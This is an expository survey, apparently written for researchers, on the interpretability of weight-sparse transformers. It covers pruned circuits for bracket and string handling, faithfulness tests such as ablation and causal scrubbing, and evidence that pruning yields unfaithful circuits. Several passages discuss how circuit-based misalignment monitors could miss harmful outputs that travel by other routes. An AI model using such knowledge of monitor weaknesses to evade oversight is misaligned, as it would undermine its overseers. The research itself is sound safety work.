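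Next, a head in layer 2 adds these three channels into one value, which is high at every opening bracket. The head's query is close to zero and its keys are the same at every token, so all the match scores are equal and the softmax gives every token the same weight. The head therefore outputs the average value over the text so far, which it writes to a channel that Gao and colleagues call the list depth.

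Finally, a head in layer 4 turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the depth as its query, and it has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention. With only one token to attend to, that token's share would be

share = e^*s* / (e^*s* + e^*c*)

where *s* is the match score and *c* is the sink. Suppose that *c* is 15 and that *s* is 200 times the average from layer 2. An average of 0.05 gives a score of 10 and a share of 0.7%, while an average of 0.10 gives a score of 20 and a share of 99.3%. Doubling the average takes the head from almost off to almost fully on. When it is on, it raises a channel that makes the model predict `]]`.

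The "depth" signal measures the fraction of tokens so far that are opening brackets. In the task's prompts this fraction is higher for nested lists, so it works as a substitute for depth.

### Two predicted failures

The substitute should break down when the number of tokens or brackets changes for some other reason. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 to the average and every other token contributes 0:

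average = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

With the same sink as before, the head switches on when the average passes 0.075.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` (wrong) |

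The long list has as many opening brackets as the short one, but its average covers twice as many tokens. The comment adds a bracket unrelated to the list.

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full, unpruned model. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, the model closed the list with `]]` instead of `]`. They also gave it nested lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the depth channel's activation and the probability of `]]` both fell, until the wrong answer became more likely.

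These failures are stronger evidence for the description of the circuit than the diagram is. Pruning selected the circuit because it works on the task's prompts, so any sensible description of it will probably fit those prompts too. The failures involve inputs that played no part in the pruning, and the model could easily have handled them correctly, which would have shown that the description was wrong.

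The long lists are more informative than the comment. A model that kept an exact count of unclosed brackets could also fall for the comment if it didn't recognise comments, but it would handle a long list correctly. Averaging would cause both errors. It should also make the depth signal shrink in inverse proportion to the number of tokens, and Gao and colleagues could follow that decline inside the model. Long flat lists would be a useful further check, because averaging should leave those answers correct, whereas general confusion over long inputs should damage them too.

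The long-list failure also appears in dense models of similar capability, so it isn't specific to weight-sparse training. Researchers might therefore be able to find weaknesses in an ordinary model by studying a sparse one. The shared failure doesn't show that the dense models also average their brackets, since other mechanisms can fail on long inputs too, and Gao and colleagues did not work out how the dense models do this task.

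Predicting a kind of failure is also easier than catching one as it happens. In the table, the short flat list and the long nested list have the same average, 0.05, but different right answers. A monitor that read only the depth channel couldn't distinguish the correct prediction from the error. It would also need the text's length and the number of brackets still open, and with those it could compute the right answer without the circuit.

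### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit tells the model whether a variable is a set or a string. In this version of the task the variable is always named `current`:

```
current = set()
for neighbor in graph[node]:
    current
```

The right next token is `.add`. Choosing it is harder than it looks because attention only runs backwards. The model processes the first `current` before it reaches `set()`, so that token carries only the name, while `set()` carries only the type. If the model only attended from the last `current` to an earlier copy of it, it would get no information about the type.

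Gao and colleagues believe the model solves this by copying twice. A head in layer 4, which attends to recent tokens, copies the name `current` onto the `set()` token. A head in layer 6 then uses the name as both query and key. At the last `current`, it attends to the `set()` token, which now carries the same name, and copies the type forward.

The two-step explanation is only partial. The first head uses one query–key channel and one value channel, but the second uses three query–key channels and two value channels. Gao and colleagues don't give each of these a separate meaning, although they did for the string circuit. Suppose the code first sets `current` to `set()` and later to `""`. Both tokens should carry the name, but the two-step explanation doesn't let us predict which one the second head would attend to more.

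OpenAI says such partial explanations are still "predictive of model behavior". But neither its post nor the paper reports a failure predicted from this circuit, so the evidence is weaker than for the bracket circuit.

The string circuit has no predicted failure either, although it suggests one. In `print("type (' to start`, a single quote appears inside a double-quoted string. The head should attend to both quote marks, whose values have opposite signs. If it attended to them equally, the values would cancel and the model would have no clear signal for which quote mark should close the string.

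### Finding these circuits without a task

In all three cases, the researchers knew what behaviour they were looking for and used pruning to find which nodes to read. They would like to work without this help, starting from a node they understand and following its edges through the model. How feasible that is depends partly on how many edges they have to follow.

| Circuit | Edges in the explanation | All edges of its parts |
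|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 9 | 41 |
| Counting nesting depth | 4 (simplified diagram) | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | No count given | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic about the string circuit. Each of its four parts has about 10 edges, so someone following two edges in a row would have roughly 100 routes to check, if the neighbouring parts have about as many connections.

The bracket circuit's six channels have about 47 edges each, which makes more than 2,000 such routes. This understates the problem, because the simplified diagram leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which add 1,217 edges and bring the total to 1,500. Gao and colleagues could treat these parts as redundant because they had examples of the task to check them on. The depth signal would also be hard to recognise without pairs of flat and nested lists to compare. Knowing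 that it is active isn't enough, because it takes different levels for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one.

The variable circuit's seven channels have only about 14 edges each, so the number of edges is less of an obstacle. The circuit is hard to interpret because it divides its task among several channels and links tokens that may be many lines apart. A researcher who looked at only one channel might see that it responds to `current` without realising that it helps to look up a type.

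Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method, which starts from single weights, gives some idea of what researchers could find without choosing a task. In Gao and colleagues' code model, about 15% of the nonzero weights had a description that held up reliably on new text. Most of the descriptions concern one token or its immediate neighbours. None describes tracking something across the whole prompt, such as whether a string is still open, so the method would probably miss nesting depth.

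The choice of description matters a lot for one weight in the string circuit, which stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. When the Python function could use only the current token, its best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the function could look back up to eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Even a good score shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

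Researchers will probably depend on pruning even more when they study more complicated behaviour. In a comment on Gao and colleagues' forum post about the work, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think automated tools may have to interpret them. Nobody could check by hand whether pruning had kept the right parts of such a large circuit, and any mistake would carry over into the explanation. Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning already makes such mistakes in small models, where it can return a readable circuit that the original model doesn't use.

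## Testing whether the circuit is what the model really uses

Researchers have two standard tests of whether the full model uses a circuit. These catch some unfaithful circuits, but others pass both.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. It is necessary if the behaviour fails when they ablate only the circuit. Arora and colleagues measure both with the faithfulness score from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but ablate with averages instead of patched values. The score should be close to 1 for the circuit and close to 0 for everything outside it. Suppose the right answer is ahead by 4 in the full model, by 3.6 in the circuit alone, by 0.4 in the rest of the model, and by 0 with everything ablated. The scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the circuit does well on both tests.

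Arora and colleagues, like many researchers, call the circuit's own score "faithfulness". But a faithful circuit must also reach its answer the way the model does, and neither score measures that, because both depend only on outputs. For example, a circuit that adds and one that multiplies both turn 2 and 2 into 4, and removing the nodes that read the numbers would break either one.

Gao and colleagues ran both tests. When they ablated only the few nodes in a circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed. Removing larger circuits, which did the task better, hurt performance slightly more. The collapse makes it unlikely that a complete backup exists elsewhere in the network. It is weaker evidence about what the nodes do, since a node can be essential just because it supplies a constant that later layers depend on.

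### How the choice of ablation affects the result

Both tests also depend on what replaces the missing activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested the known circuit for indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. Ablating the edges outside the circuit gave a different score from ablating the nodes outside it. When nodes were ablated, replacing their activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also report how they ablated the rest of the model.

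Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) raises three objections to mean ablation. Mean ablation can put the model into unnatural states, a risk that also concerns Haider and colleagues. Its effects on performance are hard to predict, and it removes variation that the model may rely on.

Gao and colleagues expect unnatural states to do mostly harm. They argue that unpredictable effects should make circuits look worse on average, and so are unlikely to make the circuits seem better than they are. The necessity test also offers some protection against the loss of variation, since it checks that the circuit's nodes matter.

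This defence is weaker when a mask search chooses the nodes, because the search tries a huge number of combinations and keeps those with the lowest loss. If an unnatural state helps in only one case in a million, the search may well find that case.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, which checks what a researcher claims each node represents as well as which nodes matter. Take the string circuit and the prompt `print("hello`. According to the explanation, a head copies forward the type of the opening mark, and nothing else in the prompt matters. If that is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless:

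- The value that carries the quote type can come from any other prompt with a double mark, such as `print("goodbye`.
- Any activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant can come from any prompt, including one with a single mark.

The program works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once. The key might come from one prompt, the value from another, and everything outside the circuit from a third. If the explanation is right, the model should still predict `")` about as well as before.

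Replacing the omitted nodes with random activations is a harder test of a circuit than replacing them with averages. Suppose a circuit leaves out 10,000 nodes, each of which independently shifts the output by about 0.01 from prompt to prompt. Averages remove all these shifts, whereas random activations add them together into noise of about 1 (0.01 × √10,000), which the circuit's signal must be large enough to overcome.

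Redwood Research's tests of the method showed that complete-sounding explanations can leave out a lot. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, partly detailed explanations recovered 84% or 88% of the model's performance, and a fully detailed one recovered 72%. In a two-layer model that continues repeated phrases, the simplest explanation recovered only 35%. Allowing for matches of three tokens in a row instead of one, and for some other routes for information, raised this to 86%.

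Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. To see whether nodes with the same meaning were interchangeable, they forced every node in a circuit to take only a high or a low value. This should do no harm if a node only signals whether something is present. The circuits could still do many of the tasks, but not all. Some nodes carry more than two meanings, like the depth channel in the bracket circuit. In early experiments, the circuits also did much worse when random activations replaced those of the supposedly irrelevant nodes.

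Passing causal scrubbing would not prove that the model really uses the circuit either. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a node detects. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out a part that normally suppresses the behaviour.

A researcher who helped develop the method later wrote that its negative results had led the group to abandon interpretability research. He or she doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and would rather judge interpretability methods by how well they perform practical tasks. Another researcher replied that some explanations of toy models had held up well under the test. The practical test for a misalignment monitor would be how many bad outputs it catches. But a monitor that passes on known cases could still fail on new ones if it relies on a circuit that doesn't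 faithfully represent how the model works.

### Unfaithful circuits in weight-sparse models

Drori looked for this problem in two-layer weight-sparse models trained on simple stories. Like Gao and colleagues, he found that these models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and that the circuits looked interpretable. He then compared the circuits with the full models and found four kinds of mismatch.

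Pruning can find a circuit even for a nonsense task. The model normally completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori replaced these answers with arbitrary ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and a loss below 0.05, which means it gave the arbitrary answer a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

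The nonsense circuit was three times as large, which is somewhat reassuring. It probably also uses a real ability, since the model has to tell male names from female ones to choose the right pronoun. But pruning created the behaviour, and a search for a deception circuit could similarly succeed in a model that never deceives.

Earlier studies of image models found that masks could make even networks with random weights perform well. A common control is to compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), circuits for recognising one class of image agreed with the full model on 89.4% to 90.2% of images, while random circuits agreed on at most 67.9%. A tougher control is to compare the circuit with one found for a nonsense task, because the same search is used to find both.

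Simple agreement is also misleading for rare behaviours. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, a circuit that never misbehaves agrees with it 99% of the time. *Sparse but Not Simpler* also uses a measure called κ, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and would be zero in this example.

In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belong to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends evenly to the whole prompt. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so only the name contributes much to the average.

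Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the model averages over the prompt, and so would predict the wrong weaknesses. An average should get weaker as the prompt gets longer, as the bracket signal does in Gao and colleagues' model, but a head that attends to the name should not have this problem.

A node's activation depends on its inputs, so pruning some of those inputs can change what the node responds to. For example, one node's activation is negative on female names and near zero on male names in a pruned circuit, but positive on male names in the full model. This change could be fairly harmless, since the node seems to separate the two groups in both cases.

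Two other examples are more serious because the nodes can't be doing the same job in the pruned and full models. Drori used a simplified form of indirect object identification, with prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right answer is "her". In the pruned model, one node's activation at the last token indicates the gender of the first name and lowers the score of "him". In the full model, its activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name at all. Another node separates questions from statements in the pruned model, but its activation at the end of a sentence in the full model doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. A monitor that used the nodes' labels from the pruned model would therefore misinterpret their activations in the full model.

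**Failure on new prompts.** For the prompts with two names, Drori pruned using only examples in which the names had opposite genders. There are two ways to get these right. A circuit can use the gender of the first name, which is the correct rule, or choose the opposite of the second name's gender, which is a shortcut. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender:

| Prompt | Correct rule | Shortcut |
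|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | her |

The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones. If it had relied on the shortcut alone, it would have failed on nearly all the same-gender prompts. Drori then ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15, the target Gao and colleagues use. Many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun on same-gender prompts, which suggests that they contained only the shortcut.

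Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would have exposed the shortcut. But researchers often don't know in advance which cases they need, especially when looking for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen before. The runs also gave different results on the new prompts, so a researcher who pruned only once could have found either rule.

These results may not fully apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori used zero ablation for everything except an initial comparison, because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation in his models. According to a comment on his post, other experiments generally found the opposite. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also has stronger support than any of Drori's, because they used it to correctly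 predict failures in the full model.

Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. He argues that researchers should not aim only for smaller circuits with lower loss, because this favours explanations that look good but are wrong. Every circuit he checked scored poorly on a simple measure of faithfulness, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that appear in the circuit. But he doubts that this is the right measure, because many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, so they may only have kept activations in their normal range.

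### How normalisation strengthens a weak signal

Pruning can also make a weak circuit look strong because of normalisation, which divides the residual stream's activations by a measure of their overall size before each layer and before the final prediction. Pruning removes most of what the model adds to the stream, so the divisor shrinks and whatever is left becomes larger.

Suppose the signal for the right answer has size 5 in the full model and everything else in the stream has size 50. The total size is √(5² + 50²), or about 50, so dividing by the total leaves a signal of about 0.1. Now suppose the pruned model keeps only a fifth of the signal, giving it size 1, and everything else has size 2. The total is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, so the signal after division is about 0.45. The pruned model has lost most of the evidence for the right answer but favours it more strongly than the full model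 does.

Drori tried to prevent this by freezing the divisors. For each batch of prompts, he ran the full model, saved its divisors and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the pruned signal would then be only 0.02. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

Freezing had mixed effects on faithfulness. With the larger of his two main models, circuits did better on the same-gender prompts, but with the smaller one they did worse, which surprised him. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so unlucky settings may be part of the reason. He still thinks freezing is the right approach, but it clearly doesn't solve the problem by itself.

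### Ablating at random or with an adversary

Another weakness of ordinary pruning is that it removes everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose one node outside the circuit adds 3 to the right answer's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so pruning can discard them even though each has a large effect. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find many sets whose effects cancel.

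In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested ablating random subsets of the ignored nodes instead of all of them. A faithful circuit should still work whichever subset is ablated, because the nodes it ignores should not matter. In the example, half of the random subsets would contain exactly one of the two nodes, and ablating any of those would move the score by 3. The researcher says that ablating random subsets also removes the need to freeze the divisors.

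A stricter version of the test adds a second optimiser as an adversary. The circuit search chooses which nodes to keep, and the adversary chooses which of the other nodes to ablate to maximise the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues already use this kind of adversary to train their weight components.

An adversary that chooses which nodes to ablate needs limits, or it could make even a faithful circuit fail the test. Suppose a circuit puts the right answer ahead by 4, and each of 10,000 nodes outside the circuit randomly raises or lowers that lead by 0.001. On any one prompt, about 5,000 of them raise it. The adversary could ablate exactly those nodes, which would cut the lead by 5 and reverse the answer, even though the nodes carry no useful information.

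Under the suggested limit, the adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts. Random pushes then mostly cancel out, so with 100 prompts, the best subset in this example would lower the average score by only about 0.4. A node that consistently matters would still show up. The comment gives no results for weight-sparse models, so it is unclear how much larger their circuits would become under this test.

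### Several circuits for one behaviour

Drori's runs gave different results on new prompts, but circuits can also differ while performing equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, published in May 2026, searched GPT-2 for different circuits for the same behaviour. It used DiscoGP with an added penalty for reusing edges from circuits it had already found.

For indirect object identification, this gave two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance would give but still very small. Across nine tasks, the overlap between such pairs ranged from 4.1% to 11%.

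Both circuits also passed the necessity test, since removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Yet removing the smaller circuit left more than 90% of the larger circuit's edges in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or deleting a thousand edges disrupts the model for reasons largely unrelated to the circuit. More than one circuit can therefore be both sufficient and necessary by these tests.

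The penalty explains part of the difference. Without it, two runs with different random starts overlapped by 18.5%, but only 20 edges, or 0.30% of all the edges found, appeared in every circuit over 20 runs. With the penalty, only 11 edges did, or 0.15%. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is a very strict test of agreement, because an edge that appears in 80% of runs has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20.

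Nodes overlap much more, at 64.2% for the original pair of circuits. But the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and each circuit includes about 70% of them, so two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 54%. The circuits use many of the same components but connect them differently.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also found a circuit of three edges that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output. Cutting any one of these edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or above, so the model must have other ways to do the task. The circuit still clearly matters, because cutting any two of the edges reduced accuracy to about 31%.

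The paper's theoretical explanation is that possible circuits far outnumber distinguishable effects. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 edges from 100. If the test prompts could distinguish only a million different effects, an average of 17 million circuits would share each one. The proof assumes that the effects of edges roughly add up, which is only an approximation in a real network. By the same reasoning, adding more varied prompts should partly help, because it increases the number of distinguishable effects.

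The choice of loss also affects how much circuits for the same task overlap. When Edge Pruning optimized circuits only for correct answers, the least similar circuits for indirect object identification overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the full model's predictions, the lowest overlap was 34%. Matching predictions is a stricter requirement, so fewer circuits meet it. This is a reason for concern about circuits like Gao and colleagues', which only have to predict the right token.

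Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Every circuit was for copying a token from earlier in a sequence, but the tokens ranged from common to rare. The circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens also didn't break the behaviour.

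As a check, the same tests were run on small models trained to follow two different rules, and they correctly detected two mechanisms. The paper concludes that a discovery method samples from a family of interchangeable circuits, and it recommends running the method several times and keeping the edges found in most runs.

They also warn about a common evaluation shortcut that can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the search selected. This puts missing edges back during the test, and it raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

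None of these experiments used weight-sparse models, where fewer connections might leave fewer alternative circuits. If the circuits from different runs describe one mechanism, a monitor can read the parts that most of them share. But if the model has several separate routes to a harmful output, a monitor on one route could miss the others.

### A checklist for a proposed circuit

The tests below start with the simplest and become more demanding.

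1. Keep only the circuit, and count only the edges that the search selected. If the behaviour disappears, the circuit is incomplete.

2. Remove the circuit and keep everything else. If the behaviour survives, the model has another route, and a monitor on this circuit could miss it.

3. Run the same search on a nonsense version of the task. If it finds a circuit of similar size and accuracy, the original result is no evidence that the model has the behaviour.

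4. Repeat the search with different random starts, ablation methods and frozen divisors. If the circuits behave differently on new prompts, at least some of them are wrong about the model. If they differ only in their edges, they may be versions of one mechanism, and the parts they share are the safest to interpret.

5. Compare activations and attention patterns in the pruned and full models. If a node responds to different things, its label applies only to the pruned model.

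6. Ablate random subsets of the ignored nodes, and then subsets chosen by an adversary that must use the same choice for a whole batch. If the behaviour fails, the circuit depends on nodes that it leaves out.

7. Apply causal scrubbing to the written explanation. If performance falls, the explanation omits something or gives a node the wrong meaning, even if the list of nodes is right.

8. Predict what the full model will do on unfamiliar prompts, including where it will make mistakes, and then run it. If the predictions fail, the circuit follows a different rule from the model, however well it did on the examples used for pruning.

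## Whether sparser or smaller models are easier to understand

When researchers call sparse models easier to understand, they may mean that the models have smaller circuits, that their individual parts are easier to describe, or that people understand the whole model better. A small circuit can still consist of obscure nodes, and a model can be too large for anyone to follow even if every weight has a clear label. Researchers have measured circuit size in weight-sparse transformers and used automated descriptions to test the parts, but they have hardly tested whether people understand the models better.

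### Circuit size

Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss, so the two predicted ordinary Python code about equally well. Without this match, a weak model might seem simple just because it can do less. They pruned both models on their 20 tasks and looked for the smallest circuit at each of a range of task losses. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

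They measure size by the geometric mean of edge counts across the tasks, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating the average. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary mean of 505.

Counting edges may exaggerate the difference between sparse and dense models. The program prunes nodes, and every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts as an edge. If 10 neurons and 10 of the channels they read survive in a dense model, that part of the circuit has 100 edges, even if only a few of them matter. The same number of nodes in a sparse model might have five edges. Pruning edges directly could remove some of the dense model's edges that don't matter.

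Drori repeated the comparison on models trained on English stories, but counted nodes instead. He used his two pronoun tasks and a third in which the model ends a short sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. He had kept only sentences that the dense model punctuated correctly with some confidence, which may have helped the dense model.

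Drori also showed that pruning can return circuits the full model doesn't use, so these sizes may reflect the fewest nodes pruning can find that perform the task, rather than the number the model uses for it. A more faithful pruning method would probably find larger circuits in both models, but they might not grow by the same factor. If the sparse model's circuits grew tenfold and the dense model's only doubled, the 16-fold difference would shrink to about threefold. Drori suggests repeating the comparison when a better pruning method is available.

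### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's July 2026 test, which scored weights in the string circuit, can also compare sparse and dense models. The program sets a weight to zero and keeps the places in the text that account for 90% of the total change in the model's predictions. A language model receives these places, with eight tokens of context on either side, and writes 100 candidate rules. The program keeps the rule that scores best on this text and scores it again on ten samples of new text.

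The score depends on how much of the damage disappears when the program restores the weight only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

The inverse is calculated the same way as the recovery, but with the weight restored only where the rule does *not* apply. The weight's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

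For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 too high, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 too high, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, so the weight passes. A rule that picked 40% of tokens at random would score about 0.4.

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passes almost perfectly with a rule that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. Most weights do much worse, as these pass rates show:

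| Model | Same text | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy because it counts a weight only if its average score on fresh text is reliably high. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with 70 million weights, 12% of the weights seem to have a clear description on the text used to produce the rules, but almost none of these descriptions fit other text.

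Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text, though they may differ in ability. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python, and code may be easier to describe with short rules than the varied text Pythia was trained on.

The sparse models also do better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compare weights with similar effects, so the size of the effects can't fully explain the sparse models' advantage. It may still contribute, because smaller effects are harder to measure and the dense models have hardly any weights whose removal raises the loss by 0.0001 or more. In the sparse models, about a quarter of such weights pass the robust test.

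Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Some weights with a clear role may also fail because the rules can't easily express ideas such as "this word refers to a person". The rates cover only MLP weights, but attention does much of the computation in the circuits for quotation marks and brackets.

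Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zero weights need no explanation, so one could call the great majority of a sparse model's weights interpretable. This is true but not very informative. If 99% of the weights are zero and a rule explains 15% of the rest, then 99.15% of all the weights count as interpretable, but the other 0.85% include most of the connections that the model uses.

### What a neuron's label can hide

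Weight sparsity also seems to make activations easier to read. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights gave the residual stream higher kurtosis, meaning that more of a channel's variation comes from rare, extreme values. A channel that is strongly active only occasionally is more likely to have a single clear meaning. They judged randomly chosen nodes "somewhat interpretable", but caution that their models are unlikely to represent very complex concepts.

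Even a neuron with a clear label can have several functions. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 strongest of its 86 incoming weights. Some raise its activation on verbs of speech, while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", on "would" and "could", or at commas and full stops. Someone who knew only the label would not expect punctuation to affect the neuron. Parts of this account are tentative because not all of the 20 weights pass the test individually.

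In Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, which limits active neurons instead of weights, one neuron in the circuit that predicts "eat" seems to represent hunger. Forcing its activation strongly negative made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" more likely. This supports the hunger label better than a list of matching passages, because it shows the neuron affects the output in the expected way.

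### Larger models with fewer connections per neuron

In a weight-sparse model of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues call this a trade-off between capability and interpretability. They improved both by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same.

A wider model has more places to put each nonzero weight, and the choice of place carries information. The number of bits needed to say where the nonzero weights are grows roughly as

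*L*₀ · log₂ *N*

where *L*₀ is the number of nonzero weights and *N* is the total number of weights. Making *N* ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits for each nonzero weight. The wider model can therefore represent more computations with the same number of connections. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, which makes it easier to trace.

A smaller model is therefore not automatically easier to understand. What helped in these experiments was having few connections per neuron.

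One of Gao and colleagues' measures gave a partly contrary result. They forced every node to take only a high or a low value and compared how much the task loss rose in different models. The increases could be compared because they had first pruned every circuit to the same loss.

The results were noisy. Widening the model at a fixed number of nonzero weights generally made nodes easier to reduce to on-or-off values, which fits the results for circuit size. But allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed total size also helped, even though it made the circuits larger.

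The reason is unclear. A model with very few connections may need fewer of them if it gives one signal several levels, as in the bracket circuit. The rounding might also do less damage to larger circuits because each node matters less. Some nodes that can't be reduced to on and off are still easy to understand. For example, certain attention keys grow steadily through the text, which lets a head attend more to recent tokens.

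### Size in ordinary dense models

Making a dense model larger doesn't seem to make its units easier to read. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about units in nine image classifiers with 7 to 89 million weights. Each question showed images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, and people then chose which of two new images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. The 80% figure overstates how easy the units are to read, because the new images were extreme cases and people did far worse when the researchers chose less extreme ones.

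Zimmermann and colleagues had thought that larger models might rely less on superposition because they have more units. But larger dense models also have more connections, and they may use the extra units to learn more concepts.

In dense language models, a circuit can be a smaller share of a larger model and still have more edges. On a task that involves copying a token, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept 29% to 32% of the edges in Pythia-70m but only 2.5% to 3.2% in Pythia-1.4b. With 384 attention heads to the smaller model's 48, Pythia-1.4b has about 64 times as many pairs of heads. If the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of pairs, its circuit has about six times as many edges. The circuit in Pythia-1.4b also matches its full model's predictions less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.51 to 0.65 compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for Pythia-70m.

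*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three kinds of circuit in six language models and found that the design of the attention layers mattered more than the number of weights. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, stayed stable across inputs, and failed cleanly when the researchers ablated those heads. In models of similar size whose heads each have their own keys and values, the circuits were more spread out and harder to disable. It is hard to be sure that attention is the cause, because the study covered only six models, which may also differ in training data and other ways.

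### Earlier studies of pruning and sparse attention

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) examined whether pruning makes a network easier to understand. Removing surplus weights might expose a simpler structure, squeeze concepts together and obscure them, or make no difference.

Researchers pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 by 20% at a time, retraining it almost from the start after each round. They then counted how many of 2,048 units responded to a recognisable concept, such as a colour, an object or a type of scene. The count stayed about the same until only about 17% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. By this measure, pruning did not make the network's units easier to understand.

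This finding is compatible with the results for weight-sparse transformers. Frankle and Bau kept the network's width fixed, and their pruned networks were much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, whose sparsest models keep one weight in a thousand. Frankle and Bau also studied what each unit responds to rather than the connections between units, where weight sparsity should help most.

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a smaller classifier, ResNet-18. Moderate pruning made its saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, more concentrated and more faithful to the network. But a saliency map only shows which pixels mattered, so it can improve without the network's internal computation becoming any clearer.

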